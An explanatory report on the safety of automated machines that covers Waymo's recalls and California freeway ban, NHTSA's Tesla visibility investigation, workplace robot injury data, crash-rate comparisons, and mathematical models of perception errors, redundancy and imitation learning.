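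In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company said the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or done both. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, recalled that it "started freaking out" where the lanes merged, The Washington Times (2026) reported. His account fits a car that prioritised avoiding the traffic beside it over avoiding the cones, but a passenger cannot see what the software detected.

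Waymo stopped freeway driving again and began to update the cars on 16 June. It described the remedy only in general terms in the report it sent to NHTSA a day later, but gave more detail in the amended version of 2 July. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it tracked planned roadworks and gave its remote staff more ways to help. Freeway service started to return on 25 June, and every car had the update by 29 June.

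Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times. On 6 November the company released an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered lanes marked with cones as closed for construction.

The date of those last entries matters because it determines whether the update had already gone out. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways, saying they pose an* (2026) says three cars entered Route 101 on 5 November, a day before the update. If this is the same event, the later date is more credible. Waymo's own report gives that date even though it makes the update look worse, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, also places the entries in the previous week.

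California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department noted that the latest entries came after restrictions and corrective action in response to the events of 18 May. It also cited an incident on Highway 280 in which a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets.

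The other November recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, then was in a collision after something briefly hid the officer from view. The car most likely treated the officer's disappearance as the end of the instruction, whereas a human driver would remember the signal. Uber's test car had a related weakness, since it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November.

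The collision may be one that happened in Austin in May 2026. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* describes a Waymo car that stopped at a junction where police were directing traffic, moved off once the cross traffic had cleared and was involved in a collision with another car. No published source confirms that these are the same collision. If they are, about half a year passed between the collision and the completed update.

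### Why the June remedy did not hold

Waymo described the June defect as involving construction zones and the November defect as involving closed lanes. If these are separate problems, the June remedy could have worked and left the other one unsolved. That explanation is hard to accept for the three lane entries on 9 November, because those lanes were closed for construction and marked with cones, much like the lane that seven cars entered in May.

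Another possible explanation is that the 11 entries involved newer cars. The November recall covers the sixth generation, which the June recall did not. The published accounts do not break down the entries by generation, so they do not show whether the repaired cars had failed again.

The remedy may also have made the entries rarer without ending them. Waymo listed 13 entries in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn, or 3.4 and 2.5 per thousand cars. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The comparison also does not adjust for how far the cars drove on freeways, and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring.

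The autumn count begins on 1 October, 14 weeks after freeway service began to resume. If no car entered a closed lane during those weeks, something probably changed in the autumn, such as the software, the routes or the amount of roadwork. The school-bus fault arose from such a change, when a new software release broke a rule that had worked until then. If Waymo just chose 1 October as the start of its count, the remedy may have been weak from the beginning.

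Waymo had little road experience with the remedy when it filed the amended report on 2 July, a week after freeway driving resumed. In the spring, entries had occurred on 3 of 38 days. If the new software had changed nothing and such days had continued at the same rate, the chance of a week without an entry would still have been about 57%. Waymo would have needed about 38 days without an entry to rule this out with 95% confidence. Simulations can supplement this experience by replaying the recorded entries, but success in simulation mainly shows that the software can now handle those scenes.

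The June software remedy improved the response to emergency vehicles when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. If the car on Highway 280 did not detect one, that improvement would not have applied when it came up behind the police.

This sequence supports California's decision to demand a demonstration before it lifts the ban. Waymo had already resumed freeway driving after one remedy, and its 6 November update did not prevent three more entries within days. The autumn entries led to no collisions, which is somewhat reassuring, but cars driving at speed near road workers could kill someone in the first collision.

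### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

Restricting a system to certain operating conditions protects nobody if the system doesn't detect when those conditions change. NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), has this defect. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, so the system relies on cameras alone to detect the road ahead. Tesla introduced software that was supposed to detect when glare, dust or fog had degraded the images and warn the driver, who must watch the road throughout.

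NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) records that the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, by the time it completed the first stage on 18 March 2026. The agency then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The investigation covers about 2.41 million cars.

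In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not recognise the poor visibility or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes, and in each of these the system also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Software that does not recognise glare can treat missing information as free space, as the Washington forklift did.

Like Summon's users, these drivers need time to intervene, so an alarm one second before impact comes too late even for someone who reacts normally.

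Tesla began to develop an improved detector of poor visibility on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. By the company's own analysis, the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also announced in April 2025 that a technique it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare. Even if it does, no processing can recover light that dust or fog scatters or blocks before it reaches the camera. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the improved detector or which cars had it.

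The count of nine crashes may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that it could not identify every crash in which the system was active because of limits in its data and labelling, and the agency believes that some crashes went unreported for this reason.

### Reports written by the maker

Recall reports are valuable because the maker has the recordings and knows the software, but it also chooses what to explain. The form has a field for the cause of the defect, but in all six Waymo recalls from February 2024 to June 2026, that field is blank or marked as not reported, and any explanation appears in the description of the defect. For the school buses, Waymo traces the error to a particular release and a conflict between two rules. For the construction zones, it gives two explanations joined by "and/or". The amended report repeats them unchanged, although Waymo had planned to restrict freeway driving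 until it could identify the root causes.

A company that reports readily can look worse than one that does not. Waymo filed a recall after one empty car hit a pole, while Tesla's Summon feature was involved in 97 known crashes without a recall. Waymo also found the first of the school-bus events through its own monitoring, and no police officer had issued a citation for it. A company with poorer data would have had less to report, so a count of recalls partly measures how well a company observes its own cars.

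However, Waymo sometimes acted under pressure. It filed the recall for chains and gates 364 days after NHTSA opened an investigation, and the one for the towed pickup after five discussions with the agency. NHTSA told the company that the school bus investigation began with a media report. Waymo calls its recalls "voluntary", but the term covers everything from a quick response to a single accident to a filing made about a year after an investigation opened.

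The number of recalls is also a poor guide to how much harm the cars do. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. Two federal agencies opened investigations, but none of the eight recalls concerns this collision. A recall requires an identifiable defect, and a serious accident may not reveal one. But recall reports can expose dangerous behaviour before it hurts anyone. None of the 12 cited school-bus passings or the 11 entries into closed lanes in the autumn led to a collision, so a crash register would not include them.

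## Injury registers and crash rates

Unlike recall reports, which can describe defects that have injured nobody, injury registers record injuries. They are therefore the natural place to look up how often automated machines hurt people, but they contain little about why a machine moved. One driverless car company also publishes the miles its cars have driven, which allows a comparison of their crash rates with those of human drivers.

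### Injuries and deaths from robots at work

US employers must report to OSHA any work accident that hospitalizes an employee or causes an amputation or the loss of an eye. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in these reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54, mostly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly fractures to the legs and feet.

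The researchers then analysed the written description of each accident for the task, the trigger and any contributing factors. They concluded that workplaces need guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities. This recommendation suggests coverage gaps or performance limitations, since a system that reliably detects a standing person can still miss a hand or a foot. But it doesn't show how many accidents involved sensor failures, and the researchers also asked for more detailed and better structured descriptions.

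*Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* (2025) comes closest to a breakdown by cause. It sorted 303 accident reports into seven types. "Unexpected activation" accounted for more than 60%, and "sensor and signal communication errors" formed a separate type that became more frequent in later years. Because the types overlap, sensing errors could also have caused some of the unexpected activations, so their share of the accidents isn't necessarily below 40%. For example, the Washington forklift restarted unexpectedly because its sensors no longer detected anything, so that accident could reasonably be classed as either type.

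Deaths are easier to count than injuries. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) searched the government's census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", and confirmed 41 deaths. Seven involved mobile robots. Thirty-two of the case descriptions mentioned that a robot moving under its own power had hit the victim, and 24 mentioned maintenance. Twelve of those 24 victims were unjamming a machine, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

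Layne's figures also show how a change in record-keeping can look like a change in danger. Descriptions mentioned maintenance in 42% of the deaths up to 2004 and in 73% of later ones. However, census staff had much more room for text from 2011, and the share of descriptions that named the type of robot also rose between the same two periods, from 53% to 91%. Maintenance may have been just as common in the earlier deaths but recorded less often.

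Most injuries are far less serious than these. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched the state's insurance claims for similar keywords. Three reviewers read each of the 2,399 results, and the team accepted 1,076 as robot-related. About 85% of these led to no more than a week off work. Fixed robots accounted for 87% and mobile ones for 6%.

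The Ohio claims allow a rough upper limit on the share of injuries caused by perception errors. An object or a piece of equipment struck the worker in 301 claims and caught or crushed them in 144, which together make up 41% of the total. Most of the rest were strains, falls, harmful exposures and cases in which the worker bumped into something, all of which perception errors are unlikely to cause. In at least 202 claims the robot had no power. The true share is probably far below 41%, because a robot arm that repeats a fixed movement behind a fence may not use perception at all.

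Robot-related claims fell by 51% over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues partly credit new safety standards. That is plausible, but they could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers. The claims also provide little evidence about warehouses, since only four came from all of transport, warehousing and utilities. The number may be so low because most very large employers in Ohio insure themselves and so do not appear in the data.

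### The missing code

Layne and the Ohio team, like the Washington investigators, had to search by keyword because there was no standard code for robot injuries. The US classification system sorted machines by what they do, so a surgical robot shared a code with many other kinds of medical equipment. Layne adds that nobody has agreed on an unambiguous definition of a robot, and Layne's keywords did not include "AMR", the usual abbreviation for an autonomous mobile robot. The counts are minimums because keyword searches can miss cases.

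The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since added a heading for "autonomous or robotic system failure" to its classification system's list of contributing factors, starting with 2023 data. The new version also distinguishes injuries during a machine's normal operation from those during maintenance or a malfunction. According to the Bureau's *Occupational Injury and Illness Classification (OIICS) Manual*, the revision makes 2023 a break in the series, so a jump in that year is not evidence of a trend.

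The new heading should make cases easier to find, but it won't show what share of accidents perception errors cause. A clerk has to decide whether to use it based on a short account of the accident, which in an Ohio claim is one to three sentences long. "The robot moved and hit his leg" could describe an error at any of the six places where one can enter. The word "failure" is also a problem. In many of the cases above every part worked as built, so a clerk could correctly leave out the Washington death, for example.

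### Amazon's warehouses

Robots can also change how often people get hurt without touching anyone. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compared Amazon warehouses that use robots with traditional ones. The robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries, meaning those that made somebody miss work, and 77% more non-severe ones. The sample covered more than 140 US warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* says the non-severe injuries were mainly sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems, after which people often moved to lighter duties.

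The explanation for the fall is that robots took over much of the heavy lifting and long walks. The researchers blame at least part of the rise on the pace of work, and they tested this with busy periods such as Prime Day and Black Friday. They could not simply compare busy periods with quiet ones, or robotic warehouses with traditional ones, because every warehouse is busier in those periods and the two types may differ all year round. They therefore measured how much sprains and strains increased in busy periods relative to cuts, fractures and bruises, and found that this relative increase was larger in robotic warehouses. Neither a permanent difference between the buildings nor a general rise in accidents at busy times can produce this pattern.

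This is consistent with workers' online posts, which described targets in robotic warehouses two to three times as high as in traditional ones. Carrier Management (2020), citing the news organisation Reveal, reported that workers were expected to handle about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses and up to 400 in robotic ones. Even if Amazon's robots made no perception errors, workers would still strain their shoulders keeping up with them.

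Other figures for the same company conflict with the first finding. OnLabor's *Amazon's Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites a count by the Strategic Organizing Center, a group of labour unions, in which the robotic sites had a 54% higher rate of serious injuries in 2019. But Amazon says its robotic sites had lower rates in 2022, both for all recordable injuries and for injuries that caused lost work time.

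Different definitions could account for some of this. If the unions' "serious" injuries include those that put a worker on light duty, their count combines severe injuries, which fell, with non-severe injuries, which rose. The combined rate rises if a traditional warehouse has more than about 52 non-severe injuries for every 100 severe ones. A 54% rise would require about 400 for every 100, so other differences between the buildings probably contributed. The study by Burtch and colleagues is the best of the three because it tests an explanation, though Amazon did not choose at random which warehouses got robots.

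### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo publishes a running comparison between its cars and human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026 the cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
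| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

Waymo chose the methods and owns the cars, so its results call for caution. But its crash reports are public, its methods are described in peer-reviewed papers, and an independent study found largely similar results. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a US research institute funded by insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than among human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police.

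The hardest part of comparing robotaxi and human crash rates is deciding which crashes to count. Until the rules changed in 2025, robotaxi companies had to report even a scraped underbody, whereas about half of all human crashes and a third of those with injuries are never reported to the police. IIHS researchers reviewed 736 driverless and supervised crashes from several companies and judged that only 22% were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report. Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this correction, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

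The choice of benchmark matters more within single cities. Waymo weights the human figures towards the districts where its cars drive most, which is reasonable because dense districts have more crashes. This gives a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's San Francisco rate is 90% below the San Francisco benchmark, but would be 73% below the Los Angeles one. IIHS found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was only 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and was 4% higher in Austin, although the Austin sample was small.

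Another objection is that "human drivers" include drunk people and people in old cars. Waymo accepts that a comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be useful, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. Old cars seem to account for little of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance data in which Waymo's cars led to 90% fewer injury claims than the newest human-driven vehicles and 92% fewer than all human-driven vehicles. The insurer Swiss Re carried out the comparison together with Waymo.

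Nobody can yet make a similar claim about deaths. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Philip Koopman, who has long studied the safety of self-driving vehicles, says that Waymo would need a billion miles to make one. The US road death rate supports his view. At roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, 271 million miles of average driving would result in about three deaths. If Waymo's cars were twice as safe, the expected number would be one or two, and chance could easily hide a difference that small.

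### How recalls and a low crash rate fit together

Waymo can have both a low injury rate and eight recalls in under three years because the crash rate is an average over every mile, while a recall concerns one kind of scene. Almost half of the reduction in injury crashes comes from having fewer collisions between vehicles at junctions, where Waymo had 15 and human drivers would have had about 404. Avoiding those collisions takes constant attention and obedience to signals, and a computer doesn't get tired or look at a phone. The recalls concern rarer problems, such as a pickup towed backwards or a police officer who disappears from view.

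A defect can be dangerous and still barely change the average crash rate. Suppose a new fault caused one extra injury crash every 10 million miles. Over 271 million miles, that would add 27 crashes, but the reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers would only fall from 82% to 80%. A regulator who watched only the rate could take years to notice the fault.

The comparison also leaves out many of the incidents that led to the recalls, because they either injured nobody or happened on freeways, which Waymo's human benchmarks exclude. The rate also combines several years of software versions, so it is weaker evidence about a new update. Human drivers have no equivalent of a recall, because one person's error, such as misjudging a tow truck, does not lead to a federal report.

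The low rate is a good argument against treating the recalls as proof that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. It still doesn't justify leaving a known defect in place, because the company can fix it without losing the benefit at the junctions.

### Missing denominators

US rules require robotaxi companies to report crashes but not miles, so Waymo's comparison is possible only because the company volunteers its mileage. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox but could not calculate a rate for either. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes that the companies' safety claims have no common measure. Tesla asked to keep its number of Summon sessions confidential, so the figure needed to calculate a rate is also missing for parking.

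*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses a method that needs no mileage data, so it can cover every company that files crash reports. It compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers. If junction crashes make up a smaller share for driverless cars, the software is probably relatively good at junctions. But the comparison can't show whether driverless cars crash more often overall, because a fleet that crashed twice as often in every situation would have the same mix.

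Deaths involving workplace robots were almost level, with 19 in the first half of Layne's study period and 22 in the second, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot therefore probably fell, but Layne had no figures for how many people in the United States worked near robots, or for how long.

The missing data on hours matter most for maintenance, which was involved in 24 of the 41 deaths. If maintenance accounts for 5% of the time people spend near robots, an hour of it is about 27 times as deadly as an hour of other work; if it accounts for 30%, it is about three times as deadly. Employers could narrow that range using their maintenance logs and timesheets.

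## Mathematical models of how an error grows

Mathematical models start with the error rather than the injury. An engineer assumes, for example, that a system fails to detect the car ahead 11% of the time, and calculates what the machine will do. The calculation is often short, and its weak point is usually the assumption that errors occur independently, because one cause can produce many errors.

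### The true world plus an error

A perception error model represents a neural network's output as W + e, where W is the true state of the world and e is the error. If the car ahead is 20 metres away and the system estimates 21, then e is 1 metre. Engineers have to measure how e behaves, but they can use the model without explaining what causes the error. This is useful because nobody can write down a simple equation for how the network turns an image into a distance.

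*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this model to a cruise control that keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The modeled error consists of noise and missed detections. Noise makes each reading slightly too high or too low, by a random amount that follows a bell curve. A missed detection removes the distance reading for a while. Missed detections follow a Markov chain, so the chance of switching between "detected" and "missed" depends only on the current state and not on how long it has lasted. In the test with good conditions, a miss lasts a quarter of a second on average and a detected spell lasts two seconds, so the system misses the car 11% of the time. In bad conditions, detected spells last only a third of a second, and the share rises to 43%.

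A companion paper, *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), adds bias, a bounded error that persists from one reading to the next. Averaging reduces noise but not bias. If independent readings scatter by 0.5 metres around the true distance, the average of 25 of them scatters by 0.1 metres. But if every reading is 0.5 metres too long, the average is too, and the car settles 0.5 metres too close to the one ahead.

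Both papers prove a form of stability. They show that the squared difference between the actual gap and the desired one, averaged over many possible drives, eventually stays below some fixed number.

A simplified version shows what this requires. Suppose that a controller shrinks x to 0.8 times its size in each step when it detects the car ahead, and that x grows to 1.2 times its size when it does not. The squares of these factors are 0.64 and 1.44. If each step has a probability p of a miss, independent of the others, the average of x² changes in each step by a factor of

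0.64 × (1 − p) + 1.44 × p

This factor is below 1 as long as p is below 45%. Suppose noise also adds a random error of 0.1 metres in each step. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) then settles at 0.19 metres if the system misses 11% of readings and at 0.79 metres if it misses 43%. If it misses 50%, the factor is 1.04 and the typical error grows without limit.

If the misses stay at 11% but come in runs of five steps on average, a run has an 80% chance of continuing after each step, and every further step multiplies x² by 1.44. Since 0.8 × 1.44 is about 1.15, which is more than 1, long runs add more to the average of x² than short ones, and the average again grows without limit. The same share of misses can therefore leave the car stable or unstable, depending on whether the misses cluster. The theorem in the companion paper accounts for clustering because its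 condition uses the probability of every switch between states. It requires a set of weights under which the weighted squared error shrinks on average from each state, apart from what noise and bias add.

In the cruise-control tests, Yan and colleagues compared their controller with three common alternatives over 500 simulated runs each. All four remained stable when the miss rate was 11% and the car ahead held a steady speed. When the miss rate was 43% and the car ahead kept changing speed, only their controller remained stable, and the others had collisions after about four and seven seconds. In the companion paper's car-following test, the system missed 40% of readings, and a widely used driver model produced several potential collisions in 200 runs.

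These results depend on generous assumptions. The controller uses different settings for "detected" and "missed", so it must be able to identify a missed detection. That is realistic for a car it has been following, but not for a pedestrian it has never detected. It also still receives an estimate of the relative speed during a miss. In the companion test, a miss lasts only about a thirtieth of a second on average and the bias is one centimetre, whereas snow on a camera can last for the whole drive. The designers supplied the switching rates in advance, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that weather, traffic and light can change them. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists other errors that the models omit, including late recognition, drift in an object's apparent direction and whole regions that the system fails to observe.

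Stability also does not guarantee safety. If the desired gap is 5 metres and the typical error is 1 metre, the bound alone still allows an error of 5 metres up to 4% of the time (1²/5²), and an error of that size in the wrong direction would cause a collision.

### Stopping distance and the protective field

A machine that detects a person correctly still needs room to stop. Its stopping distance d is

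d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the rate at which they slow it. The machine covers v·t during the delay and v²/(2a) while braking.

| Speed v | Delay t | Braking a | Stopping distance d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 0.5 s | 1 m/s² | 1 + 2 = 3 m |
| 2 m/s | 1 s | 1 m/s² | 2 + 2 = 4 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.5 s | 0.5 m/s² | 1 + 4 = 5 m |
| 4 m/s | 0.5 s | 1 m/s² | 2 + 8 = 10 m |

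Suppose engineers use the top row to give a warehouse vehicle a fixed protective field of 3.5 metres. On a dry floor, the vehicle stops half a metre short of a person who steps into the edge of the field. If a wet floor or a heavy load halves its deceleration, the vehicle needs 5 metres to stop. It hits the person at 1.2 metres per second, more than half its original speed, even though the scanner and the software worked correctly.

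With the weaker braking, the same field is long enough only below about 1.6 metres per second. Designers can adjust the field for speed, load and floor conditions, which requires the vehicle to measure them, or they can size it for the worst case, which makes the vehicle stop more often in narrow aisles. The formula also assumes the person stands still. In the top row, the vehicle takes 2.5 seconds to stop, and a person walking towards it at one metre per second covers another 2.5 metres in that time.

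The delay has to include the age of the sensor reading. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, describes a robot that checks that a corridor is clear but sets off after a person has entered it. The reading was correct when the sensor took it. Checking again just before moving shortens the delay but can't eliminate it, because people also move while the robot is moving.

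### The cost of waiting for a second look

Designers can deliberately lengthen the delay by making the software wait for several detections before it acts. Suppose a scanner takes ten readings a second and each has a 1% chance of a false detection. A vehicle that reacted to every detection would brake unnecessarily 360 times an hour. If the software requires five detections in a row and the errors are independent, the chance that any given five readings are all false is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, which means about one false stop in 32 years.

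A real person also has to appear in five readings in a row, which takes about half a second. At two metres per second, the vehicle travels another metre in that time, so it needs the four metres in the second row of the table. The delay is longer if the scanner sometimes misses the person, because each miss restarts the count. If each reading has a 90% chance of detecting the person, it takes seven readings on average to get five detections in a row. At 70%, it takes between 16 and 17 readings, or more than a second and a half.

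Bad weather can cause this drop just when the ground is slippery. In a simulated approach on a rainy night, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found that detection confidence rose and then fell again, which could restart such a count.

The figure of 32 years does not hold if the errors are correlated. A reflection in a puddle that causes one false detection will probably cause the next one too. Suppose that 1% of readings are still false, but each false reading has a 90% chance of being followed by another. False detections then come in runs of ten on average, with 36 runs an hour. About two-thirds of the runs last for at least five readings, so the filter allows 24 false stops an hour. Requiring ten detections in a row would still allow 14 an hour and would double the delay. More readings from the same sensor in the same place add little information.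 The software needs data that the reflection does not affect, such as readings from a different type of sensor or a view from another angle. In a similar case, Qantas Flight 72 dived after its filter received repeated spikes that its designers had not considered.

Filters can also do harm when a real object briefly disappears from the data. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) removed the car ahead from the perception data for more than 0.4 seconds in a highway scenario. Collisions followed in 27.3% of runs. When the car reappeared, the controller treated it as new and began to brake 0.6 seconds late on average, in which time a vehicle moving at 30 metres per second travels 18 metres.

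Tracking software can bridge such a gap by assuming that the car is still there, but it can preserve an error in the same way. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain that tracking can turn an intermittent false detection into a continuous one, and that prediction can turn an error about a distant object into an apparent collision course. They also note that a sensor error does physical harm only if it survives the comparison with other sensors and all the later stages.

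### Two channels that fail together

If each of two sensor channels fails once in 1,000 demands (occasions when the machine needs the channel) and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands.

The beta-factor model accounts for failures with a common cause. Beta (β) is the share of one channel's failures that also disable the other. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and β is 5%, shared failures occur at a rate of 0.05 × 0.001, or once in 20,000 demands. That is about 50 times the rate calculated by assuming the channels fail independently.

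| Design | All channels fail together about once in |
|---|---|
| Two channels, no shared failures | 1,000,000 demands |
| Two channels, 5% shared | 20,000 demands |
| Three channels, 5% shared by all | 20,000 demands |
| Two channels, 1% shared | 91,000 demands |
| Two channels, each ten times as reliable, 5% shared | 200,000 demands |

Adding a third channel here barely improves reliability because the shared failures disable it too. Separating the power supplies or processors of the first two channels improves reliability far more because it lowers β.

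According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the nuclear industry has led the development of such methods, beginning with a guideline from 1975. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports from experience that a greater potential for common-cause failure often makes a deficiency substantially more serious. The 5% in the table is only an illustration, and a robot maker would have to find its own figure. To show with 95% confidence that two channels fail together less than once in 20,000 demands, it would need about 60,000 demands without a joint failure.

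Channels can also fail together without sharing any parts. Suppose 1% of demands occur in fog, and a camera and a lidar each fail on 10% of those demands and never otherwise. Each then fails once in 1,000 demands overall. Even if their failures in fog are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 demands, which is 100 times the rate obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates. Testing only on clear days would reveal none of these failures.

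### When another safeguard makes things worse

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that safeguards can themselves cause accidents. He considered occasional serious accidents unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and whose steps follow each other too quickly for anyone to intervene. Each added safeguard brings new parts and interactions. Going from five parts to ten raises the number of pairs that could affect each other from 10 to 45. The possible interference between Uber's radar and Volvo's was one such interaction.

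Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers on "high-reliability organisations" disagreed. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people run complex, fast-moving operations with few serious accidents. They attributed this safety record to constant training, overlapping checks by colleagues, openness about small errors, and a readiness to let the person with the most expertise decide, whatever their rank.

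A good safety record cannot settle the dispute, because Perrow also expected such accidents to be rare. The high-reliability reply depends on people having time to act. The Qantas crew of December 2008 had time to follow the new procedure, which fits the high-reliability view, but Uber's lone operator had almost no time after the alarm.

Judging by the arithmetic of shared failures, Perrow's warning about the complexity of added safeguards applies much more strongly to a third channel than to a second. With β at 5%, a second channel prevents about 950 failures per million demands. Its added complexity would have to cause more failures than that to make the machine less safe, which is unlikely in a competent design. MCAS on the 737 MAX lacked this protection because it used one sensor at a time. A third channel prevents only about one further failure per million demands, so a single new software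 fault could easily cancel the benefit.

### A monitor that shares the planner's mistake

A separate safety monitor is also a second channel, and it is useful only if it doesn't depend on the data it checks. In a hypothetical example from Yang and colleagues, a mobile robot bumps into something and the impact shifts its camera mount. The robot then estimates that an obstacle is farther from its planned path than it is, so the planner chooses a route with too little clearance. The obstacle leaves the camera's view when the robot turns, and later planning has to rely on the incorrect estimate because no new reading can correct it. If the collision monitor uses the same estimate, it may approve the route too.

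Suppose the impact turned the camera by three degrees and the obstacle is four metres away. The robot's estimate of the obstacle's position is then off by 21 centimetres sideways. If the true clearance is 10 centimetres and the planner requires 25, the robot should choose another route, but it calculates a clearance of 31 centimetres. A monitor that recalculates the clearance from the same position estimate also gets 31. Its software may be flawless and come from a different company, but β is still 100% for this fault. Tests in which the monitor catches the planner's own mistakes would not reveal this weakness.

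Yang and colleagues suggest a second camera viewing the area from another position, or a proximity sensor on a separate mount. Either could make the robot slow down or stop. Whether that prevents the collision depends on the sensor's coverage, the age of its readings and the robot's actual stopping distance. The example is invented, but the same survey notes that a defective update can cause the same fault in several robots, as happened with Xiaomi's parking cars when a shared online service failed.

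### Why learned controllers drift

The robot in this example loses the chance to correct an error by acting on it. Controllers that learn by imitation face a more general version of this problem. In behaviour cloning, a neural network learns from recordings which action an expert took in each situation. Once trained, it chooses its own actions, which determine the situations it encounters next.

Suppose a network learns to steer from recordings of a good driver, nearly all of which show the car close to the middle of its lane. When a small error takes the car half a metre to the side, the network was trained on few examples of what to do there, so its next action is likely to be worse and the car drifts farther. Testing the network on held-back recordings of the same driver would not expose this problem, because they also show the car near the middle of its lane.

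Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how bad this can get. The task has T steps, and ε (epsilon) is the network's chance of a mistake per step in situations from the expert's recordings. Each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the car is off the road. The network's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

The square has a simple explanation. The chance of at least one mistake grows with T, and so does the number of remaining steps that the mistake can spoil. With ε at one in 1,000, the expected number of bad steps is as follows:

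| Steps T | Each mistake spoils one step | The first mistake spoils all later steps | Upper limit T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 5 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 19 | 40 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 71 | 160 |

At five decisions a second, 100 steps take 20 seconds. The limit describes the worst case, and a car that easily returns to its lane will do much better. But *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that for some tasks the cost does grow with the square of T.

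The same paper introduced a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The network first learns from the expert's recordings and then controls the machine itself. The expert labels the situations the network reached with the correct actions, and the researchers add these examples to the training data and retrain the network on the full set. After several rounds, the data include the network's typical errors and the actions that correct them.

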